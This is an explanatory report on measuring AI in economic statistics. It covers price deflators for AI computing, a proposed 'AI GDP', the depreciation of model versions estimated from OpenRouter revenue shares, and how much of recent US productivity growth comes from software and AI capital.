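Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $90.46 billion in 2024 to $219.17 billion in 2025. They started from the electricity used by AI data centres, worked out how many hours of chip time it could power, and multiplied those hours by rental prices. To get real growth, the 2.42-fold increase in spending must be divided by the ratio of new prices to old. If prices fell by 38.5 percent, for example, real spending grew by a factor of 2.42 ÷ 0.615 = 3.94, or about 290 percent.

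| Deflator | Yearly price change | Real growth, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Official index for software investment | −2% | about 150% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | −38.5% | about 290% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about −70% | about 710% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | about 3,900% |

The same spending therefore implies anything from slightly more than a doubling to a fortyfold increase. The table is only an illustration, because all three AI indexes measure the price of inference, while the spending also covers training.

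Korinek and McKelvey treat training and inference separately. They assume that half of all computing goes to training and research, and they use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and each unit became nearly three times as effective for training, so real training investment grew by 788 percent. Real inference output grew by 3,754 percent.

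Their figure for growth in total AI production, 2,271 percent, is the simple average of these two rates. When growth is this fast, the result depends heavily on the averaging formula. A Fisher index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for GDP, would give about 1,750 percent from the same numbers.

### Dividing a price by a capability score

Dividing by a score assumes that a model with twice the score provides twice as much of what the score measures. That works for weight or length, which have a natural zero, but not for temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural zero either. Epoch AI stretches and shifts its raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it calls absolute values on the scale "meaningless by themselves".

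Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of about 126 and GPT-5 a score 19 percent higher. If it had instead set its two reference models at 30 and 50, GPT-4 would score about 26 and GPT-5 would score 95 percent higher. The models would be the same, but a price index that divides price by the score would fall much faster.

The draft by Bontadini and colleagues also has problems with its scores. They report that the token price fell from $45 for GPT-4 to $21 by March 2026, and the capability-adjusted price from $45 to about $8. A single model would need a score about 2.6 times GPT-4's to match both figures. Their appendix shows that the $21 model was GPT-5.4 Pro, but its adjusted price works out at about $11. The $8 matches a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $15 before adjustment.

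The appendix also does not match Epoch AI's scale. The appendix's figures for GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition, imply a score of about 86 for GPT-4, while its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply about 96. These cannot both be right, and both are far below the 126 that Epoch AI lists. With Epoch AI's scores, capability rises by only about 8 percent a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the adjusted price would fall by roughly 30 percent a year instead of 38.5 percent. Haskel (2026), who co-wrote the draft, also gives the fall as 30 percent in a short summary of the work.

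Even a corrected figure would depend on the arbitrary zero. The other two methods depend on it less. Korinek and McKelvey only need to sort models into tiers, which does not require a zero. Zhang and colleagues use market prices to estimate how much capability adds to a model's price, instead of assuming that a 10 percent higher score is worth 10 percent more. Because they use the logarithm of capability, their result can still depend somewhat on where the zero is set.

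### Benchmarks and what customers value

All three indexes measure quality with benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train models specifically to do well on them. A small model might match last year's best model on a test but write worse code for a customer. The index of cheapest models is especially vulnerable because it would treat the small model as a perfect substitute and count the whole price difference as progress.

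Customers' spending is some evidence that they value better scores. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the price of a given level of quality fell by 71 percent a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent. They could have bought the previous year's capability for much less, but mostly chose to pay for better models. The extra capability was therefore presumably worth at least the extra cost to them, though its value may not have grown as fast as the indexes suggest.

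OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because most are software developers who can easily switch models. Programming accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter classifies. Companies with negotiated contracts and people who use an AI developer's own chatbot do not appear in the data. Customers who switch less easily probably benefit more slowly from cheaper new models.

The hedonic index is the best of the three as a measure of market prices, because it has a large sample and weights models by use. Its main weakness is that it measures the price of a token rather than a finished task. The 94 percent figure is better understood as the fall in the lowest price for a given level of benchmark performance.

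None of these indexes directly measures the price of a model, which statisticians need to calculate real investment. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the price of AI services can be used as a proxy, because in a competitive market the rent on an asset falls as fast as the asset's price. This holds only if the rate of return and the depreciation rate stay constant. If developers gain or lose market power, or models start to become obsolete faster, the two prices will change at different rates.

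### A separate GDP for AI

In ordinary GDP, most sales of AI to businesses disappear into the value of other products. Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate measure, "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that buys electricity and labour from the rest of the economy. The island exports AI services, and its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. The table shows their estimate for the United States in 2025:

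| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | +109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data centre staff | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Training counts as investment in model capital, much as R&D does in national accounts. Spending on chips and data centres adds nothing to GDP because the island imports them, and the imports offset the investment.

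Several of these numbers are assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey set sales of AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, and the wages of the staff behind those services at 10 percent of that cost. The split of computing between inference and training and research has only a small effect on the total. If training and research took 60 percent instead of half, as Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic suggest, AI GDP would be about $242 billion. The markup has a larger effect. Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 percent in 2025 corresponds to a markup of about 1.67, which would raise AI GDP to about $269 billion.

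The name "AI GDP" is also misleading, because ordinary GDP includes wages, while AI GDP subtracts them as an import. The remainder is mostly gross income from owning chips, data centres and models, so AI GDP is closer to an industry's capital income than to a country's GDP. Subtracting wages is meant to separate what machines produce from what people produce, but people own the machines, and ordinary accounts already record the income from them.

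Another problem is that Korinek and McKelvey measure real investment in training by how much computing the same work would have needed with older methods. If training methods become three times as efficient, the same amount of computing counts as three times as much investment, even if the new models are only slightly more useful. AI GDP also includes the full cost of training without subtracting the value that existing models lose.

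The biggest disagreement is over real growth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in current dollars, but by 2,658 percent after adjusting for prices. In 2023 dollars, it reached $31.2 trillion, more than total US output in 2024. This is roughly what the AI of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, though customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of it at those prices.

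Timothy Taylor, an economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, makes the related objection that quality adjustments of this kind measure improvements in what is produced but don't directly measure how much buyers value them. Added speed and capability may become much less useful beyond a certain point, so a twentyfold increase in quality-adjusted AI does not mean users get twenty times the benefit.

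Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and they do not argue that official GDP is far off today. As an upper bound, they estimate that the quality improvement would have added about 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final output. They compare AI to computer chips, which improved enormously for decades but remained a small part of GDP because their prices fell almost as fast as their output grew.

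AI would probably differ from chips if it became a close substitute for workers. Customers would then compare its price to a wage instead of to the price of last year's model, so its price might stop falling so quickly. If so, growth in the quantity of AI would lead to much faster growth in spending on it, and in GDP. Whether this happens depends on how many jobs AI can do without human help, which can't be predicted from a price index.

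A satellite account would be a more conventional way to track the industry. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) also discusses this approach. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of spending and computing capacity could be used in such an account. Statisticians could publish those estimates before economists agree on a deflator, because they do not depend on a capability score.

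## How fast do model weights lose their value?

To turn yearly spending on AI models into a stock of capital, statisticians need a depreciation rate as well as a price index. Model weights lose value only through obsolescence, while AI chips lose value through both obsolescence and wear. According to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, heat and electrical stress make chips fail, and Nvidia's GB200 chip runs models four to five times as fast as its older H100.

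Zhang and colleagues, whose hedonic index tracks the price of AI services, also produced the first estimate of how quickly models lose value. They estimate that a leading model loses nearly all of its value within a year. But a developer's spending creates more than models, and the rest seems to last much longer.

### From revenue shares to depreciation

Economists prefer to measure depreciation from the prices of used assets. Hulten and Wykoff did this for machines and buildings by comparing what assets of different ages sold for at the same time. If a five-year-old tractor sells for half the price of a new one, it has depreciated by half, even if tractor prices have risen since its owner bought it.

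There is no market for used model weights, so Zhang and colleagues looked at what each model version earns. A version's weights never change after its release, which makes it a well-defined asset. They used archived pages of the OpenRouter marketplace and its official data service to work out how many tokens customers bought from each version in each of 138 weeks between February 2024 and October 2026. They multiplied token counts by posted prices to get revenue, then calculated each version's share of the revenue of all paid versions. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers.

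They used shares because the market was growing quickly. Suppose a version earns $1 million a week in a market worth $10 million a week, and a year later still earns $1 million a week in a market worth $100 million a week. Its share has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, which counts as 90 percent depreciation. Market growth raises the income of old and new versions alike, just as a general rise in tractor prices benefits the owners of old and new tractors. National accountants record that kind of gain separately, as revaluation.

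The real figures were close to this example. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than shortly after its launch. This probably overstates how well older versions keep their revenue, since OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. Either way, a developer can still make money from a version that national accountants have almost entirely written off.

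However, a version's share can fall simply because more versions enter the market. If ten equally good versions divide a market and ten more of the same quality arrive, every version's share halves. An old version still earns as much as a new one, so by the tractor test it has not depreciated. The number of versions on OpenRouter grew a great deal over these years, so some of the fall in shares may come from crowding.

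### How quickly versions lose their share

Zhang and colleagues measured the decline in each version's revenue share from its fourth week on sale, to give customers time to start using it. They followed 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at release. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks, three-quarters within twenty weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Less capable versions declined almost as fast.

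The yearly rates are in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm. If a share falls by x log points, the fraction that remains is e^−x. The central estimate is 3.2 log points a year, which leaves e^−3.2 = 0.04 of the original share, a loss of 96 percent. Unlike percentages, log points add up over time. Two half-years at 1.6 log points each make 3.2 for the year, but the equivalent percentage losses don't sum to 96 percent, because a version loses 80 percent of its share in the first half-year and then 80 percent of what is left.

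Estimates of the rate ranged from 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or losses of 91 to 97 percent a year, depending on how it was calculated. The low figures cover only versions still on sale after a year, so they exclude those that developers withdrew early. Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of different ages in the same week, which is closest to the tractor method and avoids crowding. That comparison gave 2.0 to 2.9 log points, or 86 to 94 percent a year, though it also over-represents versions that stayed on sale. The precise rate is uncertain, but on all these measures a version loses most of its value in its first year.

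Azhar found that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This allows a rough check that includes customers who never use OpenRouter. If new versions arrive steadily and each loses value at a rate of δ log points a year, the share of revenue from versions older than six months is e^(−δ/2), which equals 20 percent when δ is 3.2. The close match is partly luck, because Anthropic releases models at irregular intervals, and a popular release shortly before the count would raise the share of new models.

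### Differences between uses and customers

OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily. A company that has spent months testing a model inside its own systems will probably switch more slowly. People who use a developer's own chatbot may switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, because the developer usually changes the default model when it releases a new one.

The speed also depends on what customers use the model for:

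| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 3% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | No decline |

Programming has the most traffic and the fastest decline, so it largely determines the overall rate. In health, a frontier version loses about 61 percent of its share in a year. In translation, customers were still adopting new versions for most of the first year, and the measured share did not fall. A lawyer's or a hospital's AI model may therefore depreciate much more slowly than the overall rate, and an average weighted by use across the whole economy would probably be below 3.2 log points.

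Zhang and colleagues also checked whether model versions lost share because the applications that used them were becoming less popular. Across 277 applications, they found that older versions lost share because the applications' makers replaced them with newer ones. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the others.

### Why versions lose their share

For the most successful version from each of four developers, Zhang and colleagues counted between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rival models during its life. They then tried to work out who gained the share that older versions lost.

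A version can lose share either because customers find it less attractive or because they have found something better. To separate the two causes, the researchers took versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. They assumed that customers liked these versions as much as before, so any fall in the group's combined share had to come from the appeal of other products. They could then divide this effect among the products that gained share.

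Newer versions from rival developers accounted for about four-fifths of a frontier version's loss in value in its first year. Newer versions from the same developer accounted for 10 to 14 percent, and price cuts on older versions for almost none. These figures assume that customers are no more likely to move to the same developer's next version than to an equally popular rival. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the same developer's newer versions accounted for about a third of the loss and rivals for 79 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because a gain elsewhere in the calculation offsets part of them.

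These proportions come from only 28 versions, and the 95 percent interval for the rivals' part runs from 63 to 112 percent. That part can exceed 100 percent because other components can be negative. If the comparison group contains only versions at least a year old, the rivals' part drops to 53 percent.

The timing of releases is weaker evidence. A version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 0.24 log points in four-week periods without one. This doesn't support the explanation based on rivals, but it doesn't rule it out either, because there were only 310 periods without such a release, most of them probably for versions far from the frontier. The most dramatic single decline is also ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Its share fell by three-quarters in the four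 weeks after Anthropic replaced it with a newer version, but rivals were releasing comparable models at the same time.

Better support comes from a model of how customers choose. In simplified form, it implies:

yearly loss of share = sensitivity to capability × yearly growth in rivals' capability

Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity by comparing the shares of better and worse models on sale at the same time. A version one standard deviation (across models) more capable than another, with the same price and other features, had about 15 times its share, or 2.74 log points more. Frontier capability grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year. Multiplying this growth by the sensitivity gives 2.8 log points a year, close to the 2.56 log points that all other products took from frontier versions in the accounting exercise. The two figures rest on different information, so their agreement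 is reassuring.

If the formula is right, depreciation depends on the pace of AI progress. If frontier capability grew half as fast, a version would lose about 1.4 log points of value a year, or 75 percent. Official depreciation rates for software stay fixed for years at a time, and a fixed rate for AI models could quickly become too high or too low.

### What a developer carries forward

Zhang and colleagues treat carry-forward capability as a second asset. It consists of the methods, data and pretrained bases that a developer reuses in its next versions. They estimate that its value falls by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year (39 to 50 percent), about a fifth of the rate for versions.

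They could not observe this asset's income directly, so they looked at how long a developer stays ahead. They compared each developer's best model with the average of the five leading developers and found 47 months in which a release improved the developer's position by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The average lead then shrank from 0.51 to 0.20 standard deviations over the next year as rivals caught up. A trend fitted to the decline gave a rate of 0.74 log points a year, or 0.47 with a higher threshold for what counted as an improvement.

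This evidence is much weaker than that on versions. The 90 percent interval for the first figure runs from 0.17 to 1.42 log points, and the interval for the second includes zero. A lead is also an imperfect measure of what a developer knows. If two developers are level, neither has a lead, but both have methods and data that would cost a newcomer billions of dollars to recreate. The extra revenue that followed a successful release also did not measurably decline within a year, which suggests that carry-forward capability might last longer than the estimate implies.

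### Official rates and server lives

Statisticians have no separate depreciation rate for AI models. In American accounts, they would apply the rates for software or R&D. BEA calculates the software rates by dividing 1.65 by an assumed service life. Prepackaged software has an assumed life of three years, so its rate is 55 percent a year (1.65 ÷ 3). Custom software and software that firms write for themselves have an assumed life of five years, so their rate is 33 percent.

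The 1.65 in this calculation is an average for equipment, based partly on the prices of used tractors and construction machinery. BEA chose the service lives by judgement when it began to capitalise software in 1999. Neither number comes from observing software. *Measuring Depreciation of Intangibles* (2024) identifies the difficulty of observing service lives as the main problem for other intangible assets too.

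The table compares these rates with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also supply the R&D and server figures:

| Asset | Log points a year | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 3.2 | 96% |
| Carry-forward capability | 0.5–0.7 | 39–50% |
| Prepackaged software | 0.80 | 55% |
| Custom and own-account software | 0.40 | 33% |
| R&D at software publishers | 0.25 | 22% |
| R&D at scientific research companies | 0.17 | 16% |
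| Servers with a life of five to six years | 0.28–0.33 | 24–28% |

Model versions lose value eight times as fast as own-account software, the category that in-house training most resembles. Capability that carries forward to later versions depreciates at a rate much closer to the official ones, though still two to four times as fast as R&D.

The server lives come from the owners' company accounts, and they are disputed. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers to five years in 2025 because of the pace of progress in AI. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst, Brightman, who thinks AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, which is 0.55 log points a year by the conversion used in the table. Even at that rate, model versions would depreciate almost six times as fast as the machines they run on, so a company that wrote off its models over the life of its servers would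 do so far too slowly.

### When developers retire their models

Statisticians could measure the service life of AI models directly, because developers announce when they will stop serving each one. Zhang and colleagues collected these dates for 141 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and found a median service life of 16 months. This is slightly longer than the one year that the SNA requires of a fixed asset, so a typical model would qualify.

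But a version's 16-month life is a poor guide to how fast it loses value. The official method gives a loss of 1.65 ÷ 1.33 = 1.24 log points a year, or 71 percent, well below the 96 percent in the revenue data. Developers typically announced a version's retirement eleven months after its release. By then, the median version had 2.5 percent of its peak share on OpenRouter and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue there. Retirement mostly ends a long period in which a few customers still use a model with little value left.

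An asset's service life, which ends when its owner retires it, is a poor guide to when it lost most of its value. A bakery may keep an old oven for years as a spare, and a developer has even less reason to withdraw an old model version promptly, since storing the weights costs almost nothing.

### Counting obsolescence only once

The user cost of capital includes both depreciation and the expected fall in the price of new assets. Obsolescence can appear in either term, so it is easy to count twice.

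Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a version of a model, and a year later anyone can create an equally capable one for $30 million. The weights are unchanged, but their owner has lost $70 million. An accountant could record this loss in two ways. If the old version is compared with a new one of the same capability, the price of that capability has fallen by 70 percent and the old version has not depreciated. If it is compared with the latest frontier version, which still costs $100 million, the price of a new version has not changed and the old one has depreciated by 70 percent. With a required return of 5 percent, the user cost is $75 million either way, made up of the $5 million return and the $70 million loss. Adding the price fall to the depreciation would count the loss twice, giving a user cost of $145 million and a loss of $140 million on an asset that cost $100 million.

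Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting all obsolescence as depreciation. With a required return of 0.1 a year and a depreciation rate of 3.2, each dollar's worth of a version has a user cost of $3.30 a year, so the version earns its full value in about four months. This calculation leaves out expected market growth, which would raise the value of versions of every age. If the market's revenue grows by 1.3 log points a year, roughly in line with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the user cost falls to about $2 a year and the version takes about six months to earn its full value.

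The same double count can occur in the capital stock. If statisticians use a deflator that falls by 71 percent a year at constant quality, $100 million of last year's spending equals only $29 million at today's prices before they deduct any depreciation. Deducting another 96 percent would leave about $1 million, although the revenue data imply the version is still worth about $4 million. With such a deflator, the right depreciation rate would be about 2 log points instead of 3.2.

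The standard formula for the cost of using an asset, given in *Measuring R&D Capital Services and the Production Account* (2006), subtracts expected price increases, so a falling price raises the cost. The main formula in the draft by Bontadini and colleagues subtracts the rate of price decline, so a faster fall in price would lower the cost. The minus sign is probably a slip, because a footnote in the draft starts from the standard formula and leads to a plus sign.

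### Gross and net investment

Gross investment is everything spent on new assets, while net investment is what remains after depreciation. If a capital stock K grows at a steady rate g, its yearly increase of g × K must equal investment I minus depreciation of δ × K. Rearranging gives:

K = I ÷ (g + δ)

net investment ÷ gross investment = g ÷ (g + δ)

Suppose a developer now spends $10 billion a year on creating models and that this spending grows by 0.7 log points a year, which means that it doubles. The table shows the results for different depreciation rates, using 0.6 log points for carry-forward capability:

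| What the spending creates | Capital stock | Yearly depreciation | Net investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only versions (3.2) | $2.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 18% of gross |
| Half versions, half carry-forward capability | $5.1 billion | $6.4 billion | 36% |
| One-tenth versions, the rest carry-forward capability | $7.2 billion | $5.0 billion | 50% |
| An asset like own-account software (0.40) | $9.1 billion | $3.6 billion | 64% |

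GDP is the same in every row, but net domestic product is $4.6 billion lower in the first row than in the last. If all spending goes into versions, more than four-fifths of it replaces value that older versions have lost.

The choice of depreciation rate already makes a large difference for the two biggest specialist developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues treated the $12.4 billion that the two companies together spent on computing for research in 2025 as gross investment. Net investment was about $2.5 billion at the version rate and about $8.3 billion at the own-account software rate.

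A smaller stock can still contribute more to growth, because growth accounting weights each asset by its user cost. With a required return of 10 percent, and leaving aside changes in the price of new models, the stock in the first row must earn about $8.5 billion a year (3.3 × $2.6 billion), while the stock in the last row must earn about $4.5 billion (0.5 × $9.1 billion). Both stocks double every year, so growth accountants would credit the versions in the first row with almost twice as much growth.

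If spending levelled off at $10 billion a year, the stock of versions would rise only from $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion and then stop growing. At the depreciation rate used for software, the stock would keep growing for years, from $9.1 billion towards $25 billion. An official rate that is too low can therefore understate the contribution of AI models during a boom and overstate it afterwards.

Developers don't report how they divide their spending between versions and carry-forward capability, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth. Even the share of computing used to create models is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey assumed it was about half, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

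One clue about the division comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as the estimated cost of the final training runs for the versions they released that year. If only the final runs count as spending on versions, the third row is the most realistic, and about half of gross investment adds to the stock. But most of the training cost estimates are rough, and some of the other computing must have gone into experiments and failed runs that were useful for only one version.

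In that case, the 96 percent rate for versions applies to a small part of the spending, and the result depends mainly on the much less certain rate for carry-forward capability. With one-tenth of the spending still in versions, the carry-forward rate's 90 percent interval of 0.17 to 1.42 log points implies that net investment could be from 32 to 74 percent of gross.

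## How much recent growth comes from AI and software capital?

Bontadini and colleagues estimate in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026) that software and the research behind it account for half of the growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024. They see this as evidence that AI is already raising productivity, but most of that software was probably not AI. Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

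### Producing software and using it

The estimate divides the economy into an upstream sector, which makes software, AI models and similar assets, and a downstream sector, which uses them to make everything else. A later draft by Bontadini and colleagues gives each sector a production function. In slightly simplified notation:

upstream: X = AS × F(KS, OS, LS)

downstream: Y = AC × G(KC, OC, LC, ZC)

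X is the output of new AI capital, and Y is the output of other goods and services. K is AI capital (software, trained models and data), O is all other capital, such as servers and buildings, L is labour, and Z is organisational capital. The A terms are the levels of TFP.

AI capital appears in the upstream equation because developers use AI to build better AI. Z appears only in the downstream equation, since only AI's users have to reorganise.

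Software can therefore raise output per hour in two ways:

production effect = software industries' share of output × their TFP growth

use effect = software capital's share of income × growth of software capital per hour

If programmers learn to write bakery ordering systems in half the time, the saving is part of the production effect. If bakeries then install more software per hour of staff work, the extra bread is part of the use effect.

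### American growth since 2012

The table shows the results for American businesses outside farming, as yearly averages:

| | 2012–17 | 2017–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Software's contribution to that growth | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| TFP growth, all industries | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| TFP growth, software industries | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Software capital's share of income | 4.9% | 6.9% |

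Growth in output per hour sped up by 1.2 percentage points, and software accounts for 0.6 points of that increase. In 2017–24, the production effect was 0.37 points a year and the use effect was 0.67. The use effect was large because software capital per hour grew by nearly 10 percent a year. By comparison, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that growth in software capital contributed 0.27 points a year in 1996–99, during the dot-com boom.

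The definition of software is broad, covering the programs that businesses buy or write and research on new software products and on the software inside other products, such as cars and robots. Bontadini and colleagues used surveys to estimate that such research made up 45 percent of American business R&D in 2022. This research contributes about as much to the use effect as the programs themselves. About a third of the use effect comes from software companies' own use of software capital, so the total overstates the benefit to the rest of the economy.

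Part of the acceleration may come from a change in the statistics. In its 2023 revision, BEA began to adjust the price of cloud services for quality, but only for 2016 onwards. If the adjusted prices fell faster, the change shifted measured output from the buyers of cloud services to the software industries, which include cloud companies, and made the production effect look larger after 2017.

Growth accounting also can't show what would have happened without the software. If firms had bought less software, they might have bought other equipment instead and achieved some of the same growth.

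Software has added less to growth in Europe than in the United States. In 2015–19 it contributed 0.47 percentage points a year in the United States, about 0.3 in the United Kingdom and about 0.2 in ten European Union countries. The true gap is probably larger, because these American figures leave out software R&D while the European ones include it. The EU's software industries are only a little smaller, but their TFP barely grew, and European firms added software capital more slowly.

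### How much of the software is AI?

Official productivity statistics do not separate AI from other software. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes American productivity figures, captures AI only through the software that businesses use. The paper reports that software investment grew faster than investment in R&D or artistic originals between 2019 and 2024. In the publishing industry, which includes software publishers, investment in prepackaged and in-house software more than doubled in 2022.

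Maharaj and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth in software investment may reflect the rise of AI. That is possible, but ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022, so it can hardly explain that year's jump in investment.

Sales figures give a rough idea of AI's share. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI made up about 17 percent of the $1.24 trillion global software market in 2025. AI developers, cloud companies and other AI suppliers sold $72 billion worth of AI software and services. Customers paid an extra $110 billion for AI features in existing products such as Microsoft 365, and $24 billion for AI agents built into those products. Older kinds of machine learning, such as forecasting tools inside business software, might add $150 billion to $200 billion, which would raise AI's share to about 30 percent.

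AI's share must have been smaller in earlier years, so most of the software capital behind the 2017–24 figures was not AI. But a small asset can contribute a lot to growth if it grows quickly. Suppose AI earned 17 percent of software's income, or about 1.2 percent of all income. If AI capital per hour grew by 20 percent a year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. If it grew by 50 percent, it would add about 0.6 points. The measured growth rate of AI capital depends on the deflator, and the available price indexes for AI differ widely.

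A better argument for crediting AI with some of the growth in ordinary software is that AI helps programmers write it. Bontadini and colleagues cite studies in which programmers became 15 to 20 percent more productive with AI. They start their second period in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But tools that write code became widely available only in the early 2020s, so they can't have had much effect on the first half of the period. Bontadini and colleagues leave open whether advances in AI caused the acceleration.

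Income shares also suggest that AI had not spread far by 2024. Since 2017, the share of income that goes to computers, software and software research has risen sharply in the software industries but only modestly elsewhere. The rise outside the software industries looks larger when Bontadini and colleagues add what those other industries pay for cloud services, but these payments cover ordinary storage and computing as well as AI.

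### Data as capital

AI models also depend on data, which American accounts mostly do not yet count as an asset. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, recalculated American growth with organisations' own data and databases counted as investment. The table shows contributions to yearly GDP growth in 2002–24, in percentage points:

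| | Data expensed | Data capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Data and databases | 0 | 0.153 |
| Other capital | 0.964 | 0.923 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| **GDP growth** | **2.203** | **2.275** |

Capitalising data raises GDP growth by only 0.07 percentage points, but it increases the contribution of information technology by about a third. The contributions of other capital and labour fall because data now account for some of the income. TFP growth falls slightly because it had included some growth that came from data.

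Revised TFP growth is lower than in the published accounts for computer systems design and publishing, and higher for legal services and education. Samuels and colleagues use Santiago Calderón's investment estimates, which exclude data created for R&D, so we can learn little about AI itself from their result.

Data can also slow growth if their owners keep them secret. *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine European countries and concludes that about half of intangible capital is essentially data. In their model, data capital adds about 0.2 points a year to growth in labour productivity, because it is more efficient than other capital. But competitors learn less from a firm when its advantage lies in data they can't see. Corrado and colleagues estimate that this may have reduced TFP growth by as much as 0.3 to 0.4 points a year.

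The loss could therefore exceed the gain, although 0.4 points is an upper limit and both numbers depend on the model. The same reasoning applies to AI models with secret weights and training data.

### Forecasts for the United States and Europe

Bontadini and colleagues also used their two-sector framework to estimate what AI could add in the long run. The result depends on how much faster TFP grows upstream than in the rest of the economy, which they call the upstream advantage:

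extra growth = upstream advantage × (upstream share of output + upstream capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income)

The first term in the brackets gives the production effect. The second gives the use effect, since firms buy more upstream capital as it becomes cheaper. For the United States they assume an advantage of 2.5 points, a share of 15 percent for both output and income, and a labour share of 60 percent:

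2.5 × (0.15 + 0.15 ÷ 0.6) = 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point a year

For Europe, they assume an advantage of 1 point and shares of 10 percent, which gives about 0.3 points. A country that imported all its software and AI would get only the use effect, or about 0.6 points of the 1 point in the American case.

The 2.5-point figure is the weakest part of this calculation. TFP in the American software industries grew faster than in business as a whole, by 2.1 points a year in 2012–17 and 4.7 points a year in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the entire 2.6-point increase in this gap to generative AI, although most of the later period came before ChatGPT was released.

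They then apply this advantage to all intangibles, including marketing, design and business processes, which together make up more than twice as much of the economy as the software industries. This has some support, because the prices of intangibles fell by 2.5 points a year relative to other business output in 2019–22. But if only software had the advantage, and software were 5 percent of the economy, the gain would be about 0.3 points.

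The forecast 1 point also can't be added in full to the 2 percent growth of 2017–24, because the upstream advantage comes from those same years and part of the gain is already included in the 2 percent.

### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less. Bontadini and colleagues report his estimate as 0.12 points a year of extra labour productivity growth over a decade, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report it as less than 0.1 points of TFP growth. The two figures are compatible because higher TFP leads firms to invest more, which raises output per hour further.

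Acemoglu starts from the tasks that workers do. The method multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect by the share of those that firms could profitably automate, and then by the cost saving. An OECD study that used the same method assumed roughly the following:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent

That is 0.18 points a year over ten years. Because the method multiplies three uncertain numbers, moderate changes to each can make the result much larger. If AI affected 50 percent of tasks, 40 percent of those were worth automating and the saving was 40 percent, the gain would be 0.8 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, estimated 0.7 points of TFP growth a year.

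More fundamentally, the two calculations differ on whether the gains continue. In the task calculation, AI makes a fixed list of tasks cheaper by a fixed amount, so the extra growth ends once firms have adopted it. In the two-sector calculation, AI makes the upstream sector improve faster every year, so the extra growth continues indefinitely. Acemoglu also suggests that the gains measured so far come from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that harder tasks will bring smaller gains. Neither estimate includes the possibility that AI transforms science.

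Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low now because he relied on a 2024 study of AI's possible uses, and models have improved greatly since then. Better models can do more tasks, and cheaper ones make more tasks worth automating. The estimate of 1 point allows more for later progress, but it attributes gains in software to AI even though they began before AI could have caused them. A figure between the two estimates seems most likely for the next few years, though the evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

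### Scarce chips and slow reorganisation

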